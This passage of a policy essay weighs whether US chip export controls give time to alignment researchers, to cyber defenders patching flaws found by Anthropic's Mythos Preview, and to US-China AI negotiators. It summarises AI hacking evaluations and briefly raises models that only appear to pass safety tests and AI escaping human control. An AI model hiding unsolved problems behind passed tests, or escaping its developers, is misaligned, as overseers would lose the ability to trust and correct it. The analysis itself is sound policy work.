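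The year could still help in the hard case if developers learned that they had no adequate method and stopped. If that happened half the time, and nobody else built the system instead, the overall risk would fall further, to 3.4 per cent. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would know that it couldn't. A year spent only on making models pass existing tests could make that harder to know, because developers couldn't tell whether a model that passed them all had the problem solved or hidden.

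## What can defenders do before others have the same capability?

Defenders against misuse can benefit from a rival's delay even if no American company slows down, whereas alignment researchers get more time only if one does. If an American company builds a model that can break into computer networks, it can give the people who run those networks access to it before anyone else has one as good. They can then find and fix weaknesses before a Chinese company builds a similar model or gives one away. Each month that chip controls add to the gap gives them another month for repairs.

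The company has to give defenders access to the model first. If it sells the model to everyone at once, defenders have a head start only over attackers who can't bypass its safeguards.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She is responding to the view that the only way to prevent catastrophic misuse is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and adding technical safeguards. Toner agrees that the danger is serious, but thinks lasting denial would fail and would threaten people's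 freedom.

Toner's argument depends on two opposite cost trends. Training the world's best model costs more each year, while training a model with any given level of ability costs less. A policy aimed at the most capable models therefore has to cover only a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but one that tries to keep a fixed ability from everybody, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

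She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because a bomb requires enriched uranium. By contrast, a trained model is a file that anyone can copy.

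Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that better chips and training methods let small developers reach performance that only large ones could afford before. The same improvements let large developers go further, so they will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will get it some time later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws on this work and gives GPT-3 as an example. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

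A tenfold fall in two years means the cost halves about every seven months. If chip controls doubled the price of computing for a developer with a fixed budget, that developer would reach a given capability about seven months later. The delay would be shorter if costs now fall faster than they did over those two years. The controls would not stop costs from falling, so the developer would still reach that capability unless the controls kept getting tighter.

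Toner therefore favours limited measures to postpone wide availability, along with better forecasts so that preparation can start earlier. She considers export controls useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many developers can build the largest clusters. Chip controls could thus lengthen the buffer by slowing the Chinese companies that train large models and release the weights, though they can do little about the people who download those models.

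She doesn't promise that preparation will be enough, and she thinks our chances are poor if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Where defenders can interrupt an attack

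Bernardi and colleagues describe how an AI capability leads to harm. Somebody develops it, it spreads, somebody uses it, and the use causes initial damage, which then has wider effects. Chip controls act on development and spread. Adaptation, as they define it, takes development and spread as given and acts on the later steps, by avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects.

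Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find, and it can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. False documents planted on its servers are a remedy if the criminal gets in anyway, because they make the stolen files less useful to a buyer. For an attack on a power grid, the remedies include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

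Many of these measures don't require an advanced model. An electricity company can buy spare equipment at any time, and that equipment is useful after a storm as well as after a cyberattack. Early access to a new model matters most for finding and fixing the weaknesses that this model, and soon others like it, can exploit. The best test of how much defenders can do with that access came in 2026.

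### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

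The model failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Neither network had people defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests therefore showed that it could take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, and many real networks fit that description.

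An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines these skills separately. On tests that mostly measured exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

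So the defenders' head start was probably larger in building exploits than in finding flaws. Building exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves someone from having to check.

### Ten thousand flaws in a month

Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these organisations found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

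Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Most companies depend on such software, and volunteers often maintain it. The model made only the search for flaws much faster. After it reports a possible flaw, an outside security firm usually tries to reproduce it and writes a report for the maintainers. They then write a patch, which everyone who uses the software has to install.

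Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserves the count from 22 May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

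Over those 23 weeks, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150 a week, so the backlog tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, at some maintainers' request, and some of those will be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Many of the flaws are less serious than Claude rated them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

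Other evidence makes the position look worse. About five months into the project, Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, could find only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, though Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Even the 629 patches protect only the users who have installed them.

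Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average is hard to reconcile with a backlog of thousands unless it covers only fixed flaws, which would leave out the longest waits. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic has a backlog too. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but the company had passed on only 1,862 findings by that route.

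Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. They could decide for themselves what to fix and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

If maintainers patch 23 flaws a week, an extra three months before attackers catch up allows about 300 more patches. Doubling that rate during a six-month buffer would add about 600. Paying people to help maintainers could therefore do as much for open-source software as several months of delay, and no foreign government would object. Anthropic has begun to support such work through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers deal with bug reports.

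### How long the buffer lasted

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long such capabilities take to reach the public by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate is close to the seven-month average lag for Chinese models' general abilities.

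AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. It considers the seven-month figure less reliable because it comes from only a few simulated networks. It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump Mythos Preview made in April, since GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before that jump.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic tested the model on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, so on that test the buffer lasted about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's broader index of cyber tests and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier,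 which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. A single test is weaker evidence than a broad index, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models because it sells closed ones. But Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in exploit building, so defenders would be unwise to count on much more than four months.

Meanwhile, American models kept improving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. If an open-weight model takes six months to match an American one, the best American models will by then be about 1.7 times as capable as the one it matched if abilities double every eight months, or 2.4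 times if they double every 4.7 months.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a further advance on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

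Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that some conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, no human security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave them an easier start than intended. Still, many real companies have weaker security than Zero Energy. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models follow it by the same four to seven months, they will have similar abilities between January and April 2027, when maintainers will probably still be working through the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

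### What fits into four to seven months

In response to the December test, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor properly (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026). Disconnecting old systems is especially difficult for factories and utilities, where old control computers often run equipment that has to stay on.

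| Defence | Time needed | Possible in 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious open-source flaw | Two weeks on average, according to Anthropic | Yes |
| Keeping to the usual deadline before a flaw becomes public | 90 days, or about 45 days after an earlier patch, according to Anthropic | Yes |
| Patching all the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported | Nearly four years at the pace of May to November 2026 | No |
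| Disconnecting old industrial systems | Little time, if the service can run without them | Sometimes |
| Replacing old industrial systems | Probably years | Rarely |
| Screening DNA orders | Depends on how quickly every supplier takes part | In part |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Depends on money and factory capacity | In part |
| Developing and testing a new vaccine | About 11 months for Covid-19 | No |

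Only the software entries rest on figures from 2026. The entries for industrial systems, screening and stockpiles are rough judgements. Toner recommends DNA screening, stockpiles and work on vaccines, but does not estimate how long they would take, and says she is no expert in biosecurity. The vaccine figure comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December.

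Vaccine developers usually can't start on a specific vaccine until they know which disease they are fighting. During a buffer, they know that attacks may become easier, but not which disease an attacker will choose. They can use the time to build factories and to develop treatments that work against many diseases. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. These projects would reduce the 11 months the next time, but most of them take longer than seven months to complete.

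DNA screening is a better fit. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders and refuse suspicious ones. This is an avoidance measure in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, since it makes a weapon harder to build. Some suppliers could start within weeks, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen, so getting the last few to join takes most of the time.

The value of stockpiling depends less on the exact length of the buffer. A government can buy masks before anyone builds a dangerous model, and a half-complete stockpile still protects some people. An extra three months of delay is therefore useful for measures like this, even if it isn't enough time to finish them.

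Delay is also worth more when attackers would otherwise get the capability before defenders finish their work. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers will get it five months after its first demonstration. In each month after that, they have a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious incident if defenders haven't finished, and a 0.2 per cent chance if they have. If the defensive work takes twelve months, a three-month delay removes three months at the higher risk and prevents 0.03 incidents on average. If the work takes four months, the same delay prevents 0.006, a fifth as many.

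In the first case, the delay is valuable even though it doesn't lead defenders to do any extra work. The backlog of 4,458 flaws suggests that software defenders are in this position now.

### Attackers can use the same tools

A tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Most criminals couldn't use Mythos Preview in April, but they could use older models, which Epoch AI thinks were already very good at finding flaws. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

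Repairs can help attackers too, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. According to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, though it failed against Chrome. A large repair programme can therefore temporarily increase the risk to people who are slow to install updates. Anthropic expects this period to be dangerous and the software to be much safer afterwards. Attackers can't use a flaw against someone who has fixed it, so defenders should gain in the long run, but only if they fix flaws faster than new code adds them.

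Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, doubts that the head start prevented much. In early autumn he argued that if somebody had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software and an increase in reported hacks followed, which people in the industry called Black October. Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" is the right word. He points out that the disruption has so far affected only organisations that run large digital products.

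GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence for Lambert's argument than it looks. By the time Z.AI released it, Glasswing's partners had spent four months fixing the flaws that such a model would find. Attackers with such a model in April would have faced unrepaired software. The absence of a disaster in September could mean that the danger was never very great or that the repairs worked, and nothing published so far shows which. Even if Lambert is right, those four months saved companies from making the same repairs in a much greater hurry.

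### Waiting until the threat is visible

Defenders often ignore a danger until somebody gets hurt. If they do that here, a longer buffer would only give them longer to do nothing. Haigh's advice supports this worry, since he acknowledged that none of it was new and that the tools and standards to prevent these attacks already existed. Organisations could have adopted them years ago.

But the buffer begins when a leading company shows what its model can do, so anyone paying attention can see the threat from the start. Project Glasswing began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the number of serious flaws recorded by the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's data rose the same month. Large technology companies responded to the demonstration without waiting for an attack. Smaller organisations, with no security team and no early access to the model, had less reason to notice and were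 less able to respond. In October, six months after the demonstration, specialists who deal with cyberattacks were struggling to keep up, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lambert cites.

Chip controls delay a rival relative to the leader, so the months they add come after the leader has the capability and can show people what it does. A general slowdown could instead add time before anyone had seen the danger, when few defenders would use it. Chip controls lose this advantage if the leading company keeps quiet about what its model can do. Independent tests before release, such as AISI's, make it harder for the company to do so.

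Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation sometimes happens by itself but usually needs deliberate effort. They compare it to road safety in Britain, where speed limits, public campaigns and greater caution among people on foot reduced pedestrian deaths over decades. A four-month buffer leaves much less time to learn from accidents, so governments may have to require some measures before most organisations see the need for them.

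### Leaks and open releases elsewhere

Chip controls can't keep a capability from criminals and terrorists if a developer outside China releases an open-weight model with that capability first. The most capable open-weight models for hacking are currently Chinese, so delaying Chinese developers does postpone public access, but a single release by an American or European company could change that.

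A model can also leak without its developer deciding to release it. Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on request in 2023, and somebody put the weights online a week later, as Bernardi and colleagues mention. Companies guard their best models far more closely now, but one successful theft would be enough to give others the model.

Both possibilities reduce the value of delay without removing it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a Chinese company would release a dangerous open-weight model six months after the first American demonstration, and a company in another country would release one after eight. If chip controls delay the Chinese release by three months, to month nine, the public still gets the capability from the other company in month eight, so defenders gain two months rather than three. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each month that the American model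 leaks, the average gain falls to about 1.7 months, and at 10 per cent a month it falls to 0.9.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, goes further in *You Can't Export Control the Future*, arguing that whether adversaries can ever get computing power is becoming less important than whether defenders can harden and monitor the systems they rely on. This is right for criminals with a downloaded model, since no export rule can reach them. Against a state that still has to train its own model, chip controls can give defenders extra months to harden their systems. But an American company could waste most of those months by guarding its model weights badly.

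## Can delay be turned into an international agreement?

Unlike alignment researchers and software maintainers, diplomats need Beijing's help to use extra time, because an agreement that limits AI in both countries has to leave each government better off than it would be without one. Chip controls could help by giving negotiators time to work out how to check compliance, giving Washington something to offer, and making Beijing worry about falling further behind. But they could also make Washington feel safe enough without an agreement, make Beijing unwilling to lock in its inferior position, and reduce trust between them.

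### Checking that the other side complies

Neither government is likely to hold back its own AI just because the other has promised to. Each would want to check that the other was complying, and large training runs are easier to check than most software because they need thousands of linked chips. Inspectors could count the chips, compare a site's electricity use with the work its owner has declared, and rerun small parts of a training run to see whether the developer's records are genuine. Counting chips is straightforward, but most methods of proving what they have computed without exposing a company's secrets are still at the research stage.

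*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a future in which countries first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They might later use it to halt frontier development until researchers had good reason to think they could resume safely. Governments that disagree about a halt could still develop this ability together, because having it doesn't commit them to using it.

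How hard it would be for inspectors to find a training run depends on its size. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The table applies this figure to Epoch AI's estimates for three models, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

| Model | Operations used in training | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Electricity |
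|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 | 8 megawatts |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | Under 2 megawatts |

Extra time lets researchers develop better ways to verify an agreement, but it also increases what they have to check. A 200-megawatt site uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide from satellites, while a 2-megawatt cluster fits inside an ordinary data centre. Kimi K2 Thinking scores well above GPT-4, so inspectors trying to catch every model as capable as GPT-4 would already have to look for much smaller clusters than OpenAI used. If training costs fell tenfold in two years, as they did after GPT-3, a run that needs 145,000 chips today would need 14,500 by the time a two-year verification project finished. Developers can also spread reinforcement learning over several sites more easily than pretraining.

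Chip controls have mixed effects on verification too. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, as Chatham House explains, and inspectors could use the same technology to check compliance with a treaty. But tracking devices on American chips would not help inspectors monitor Huawei's. If the controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, outsiders will know less about how many chips those developers have.

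Inspection also has to work in both directions. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. American evaluators could reassure Congress but would do little to reassure the Chinese government, and American companies would be very reluctant to admit Chinese evaluators.

Delaying China gives inspectors more time only for Chinese systems. Suppose a verification system takes 24 months to build, American developers reach a dangerous capability in 18 months and Chinese developers reach it in 25. The system would be ready a month before China reaches that capability but six months after the United States does. Another three months of Chinese delay would increase the one-month margin to four, but the system would still be six months late for the United States unless American developers slowed down.

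### Relief from the controls as payment

Since the controls hurt Chinese companies, Washington can offer to relax them in exchange for something, and it has already done so. In July 2025, three months after blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Trump administration decided to allow them again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. This suggests that Beijing will give something in return for chips. But Washington traded that concession for minerals, so it cannot trade the same one again for AI safety.

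Some people who work on export controls argue that Washington needs this leverage before it proposes a joint pause. If China could already buy as many chips as it wanted, Beijing would have good prospects in a race and less reason to stop than if it expected to lose. On this view, the two countries should relax the controls as part of an agreement, just as countries give up weapons under an arms control treaty rather than before signing it.

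Critics reply that Washington already has plenty of leverage over China, but that the two governments trust each other too little. Some would have preferred to offer Beijing an agreement first and impose controls only if it refused, so that China knew why the controls were there and how to end them. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration did this. Washington has not publicly promised to lift the controls in return for limits on AI, and they provide little leverage if Beijing doesn't know what would end them.

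The main difficulty is that China benefits only when Washington relaxes the controls, and relaxing them ends the delay. Washington therefore cannot count the same months both as protection against Chinese AI and as a concession to secure an agreement. A small delay also gives Washington little to offer. If Beijing thought a joint limit would set it back the equivalent of six months of progress, and lifting the controls would save it only three, the offer would not be enough.

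The difficulty is less serious if the agreement itself limits what both countries can build. China could then use additional chips to run existing models in its hospitals and factories without training more advanced ones. The United States would lose the benefit of the delay only if the agreement collapsed, leaving China with the chips. By the Institute for Progress's figures, four times as much compute would put Chinese developers about three to 6.5 months further ahead. With an assumed 30 per cent chance of collapse, the expected loss is about one to two months. That could be worth accepting for a slowdown that reduced the danger to both countries. But inspectors would have to be able to tell whether a chip is running an old model or training a new one, so this kind of exchange has to wait until they can.

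Washington could also let Chinese companies rent chips rather than buy them, so that it could later withdraw access. Because the November 2026 rule covers overseas rentals, the Commerce Department could grant Chinese companies temporary licences and renew them while China complied. China already uses its own export controls this way. It suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. When China expanded its rare-earth controls in 2025, Sinocism's *US “seriously distorts and exaggerates China’s measures* pointed out that even if Beijing suspended them, it could reimpose them at any time.

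Temporary relief is also worth less to the country that receives it, because it can be withdrawn. A Chinese developer that planned its next model around rented American chips could lose them halfway through training. When Washington allowed the sale of H200s, Beijing told companies to hold off buying them, which suggests that it already places little value on supplies that depend on American permission.

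Chatham House's April 2026 comment, whose title says that export controls "are not the best bargaining chip", gives two other reasons to doubt their value. Enforcement has been leaky, and the controls focus on hardware although AI capability now depends on much else. A government will not concede much for hardware that its companies can smuggle, rent or replace with better software. The first objection has weakened since the United States moved to restrict overseas rentals, the largest loophole. Moonshot's fear that its next model could take twice as long suggests that relief from this restriction would be worth something. The second objection is still strong, because distillation and better methods could let China do without much of what Washington can offer.

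A president may also find it harder to offer relief from chip controls. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that they were signalling a push for strict controls on the best AI chips. Amodei has asked Congress to pass three chip bills. Such laws could make the controls harder to evade but also harder to trade away, because the Commerce Department can suspend its own rules, while a president usually needs Congress to change a law.

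### When both sides would accept a freeze

Washington could instead offer no relief and hope that Beijing will agree to slow down because it expects to fall further behind. Whether this works depends on how each government expects the race to go.

Suppose China is seven months behind, and the two countries could agree to slow down together and keep the gap at seven months. Suppose also that each government values the extra safety as much as two months of relative position. In the table, a government's net gain is those two months, plus any months of position it gains or minus any it loses, compared with what would happen without an agreement.

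| Gap both expect without an agreement | China's net gain from a freeze at seven months | America's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −2 | +6 | China refuses |
| 7 months | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| 12 months | +7 | −3 | The United States refuses |

Both governments gain from this agreement only if they expect a gap of five to nine months. Chip controls that raised the expected gap from three months to seven would therefore make the agreement possible, but controls that raised it to twelve would rule it out.

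The two governments could negotiate a different gap. If both expected a gap of twelve months, both would gain from an agreement that held it between ten and fourteen. If both expected three, the range would be one to five. The range stays four months wide because its width depends on how much the governments value safety. If the two sides can bargain over the gap, the controls in this example get the United States better terms but don't make an agreement more likely. More evidence that AI is dangerous would widen the range, whichever country was ahead.

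The example assumes that both governments expect the same thing, but they probably don't. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates the talks. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Most measurements put the lead at between three and ten months.

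If Beijing expects the gap to shrink to three months while Washington expects it to grow to twelve, each thinks it would lose by freezing the gap at seven, so both refuse, although at least one of them must be wrong. Tests that both governments trusted could bring their expectations closer together. Talks about how to test models could have this benefit even if they produced no limits.

### The Baruch Plan

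The United States once tried to turn a much greater technological lead into an agreement. On 14 June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could help a country build a bomb, and it would inspect the others. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share what it knew.

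The Soviet Union objected above all to the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, and Washington would have had a large say in when the system was ready. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the details of control separately. He also wanted to keep the veto, since most members of the commission usually sided with Washington. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

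The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A year earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953. The American monopoly had lasted about four years, far longer than any delay that chip controls have caused. In that time the United States had gone from a handful of bombs to well over a hundred, but the two countries had not reached an agreement. They first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States.

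Soviet leaders refused the Baruch Plan partly because they expected to catch up. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had supplied detailed American designs. A freeze would have made permanent a weakness he thought was temporary. Baruch's offer to dispose of American bombs was substantial, but the disposal would have come last, and Moscow would have had to trust Washington to carry it out. An offer to lift chip controls only after China had proved its compliance would have the same flaw. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that let foreign inspectors into the country, so disposing of the bombs earlier might not have helped.

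The comparison fails in several ways, some of which make an agreement on AI look easier. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, while China's models are only months behind, so a freeze would put China at less of a disadvantage. Countries built nuclear weapons to threaten their enemies, but an AI system that escapes its developers could harm their own country first, so each government has a reason to be careful even if the other is not. China also still uses American chips, and Washington could offer to restore the supply. It had no similar offer to make in 1946, because the Soviet bomb programme didn't depend on American supplies.

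Other differences make agreement harder. An AI model can be copied onto a hard drive, unlike a uranium enrichment plant. Baruch offered to give up the atomic bomb, but Washington has not offered to give up any AI system. In 1946 the American government also owned the technology it was bargaining with, whereas today it would have to bind several private companies that earn billions of dollars from AI.

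### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper, reported in *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* that no second meeting followed in that series.

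In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese report, says China's account of the meeting repeated the American wording, and that the Geneva talks had apparently not covered the subject. Both countries gave up little by making the promise, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the agreement included no inspections.

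When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. In Washington that September, they named it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted as the leaders' next meeting.

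An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers and Beijing mistook it for a deliberate attack. For a channel to work, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. They could do much of this in months and without revealing how their best models work, although Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on protecting sensitive information.

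On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to go further, with the US and China sharing good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The meeting produced little new. Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders and talked with Xi the next day. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, but neither announced a limit, an inspection or a schedule.

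Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some restrictions on AI would be good, at least at a minimum level. Asked what the minimum was, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that he also told Fox News the two countries would work together on sensible rules for AI. This position is friendlier than the one he took in September, but it commits him to nothing.

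The rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on the day the two leaders talked. China's foreign ministry did not mention chip controls in its account of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

| Date | Result | American chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | One meeting in Geneva | Washington had tightened the controls seven months earlier |
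| November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Washington banned the sale of fast memory weeks later |
| May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | Washington had begun considering H200 sales in January |
| September 2026 | Named dialogue and planned incident channel | The H200 policy had been in place since January |
| November 2026 | Promise of more cooperation | The rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day |

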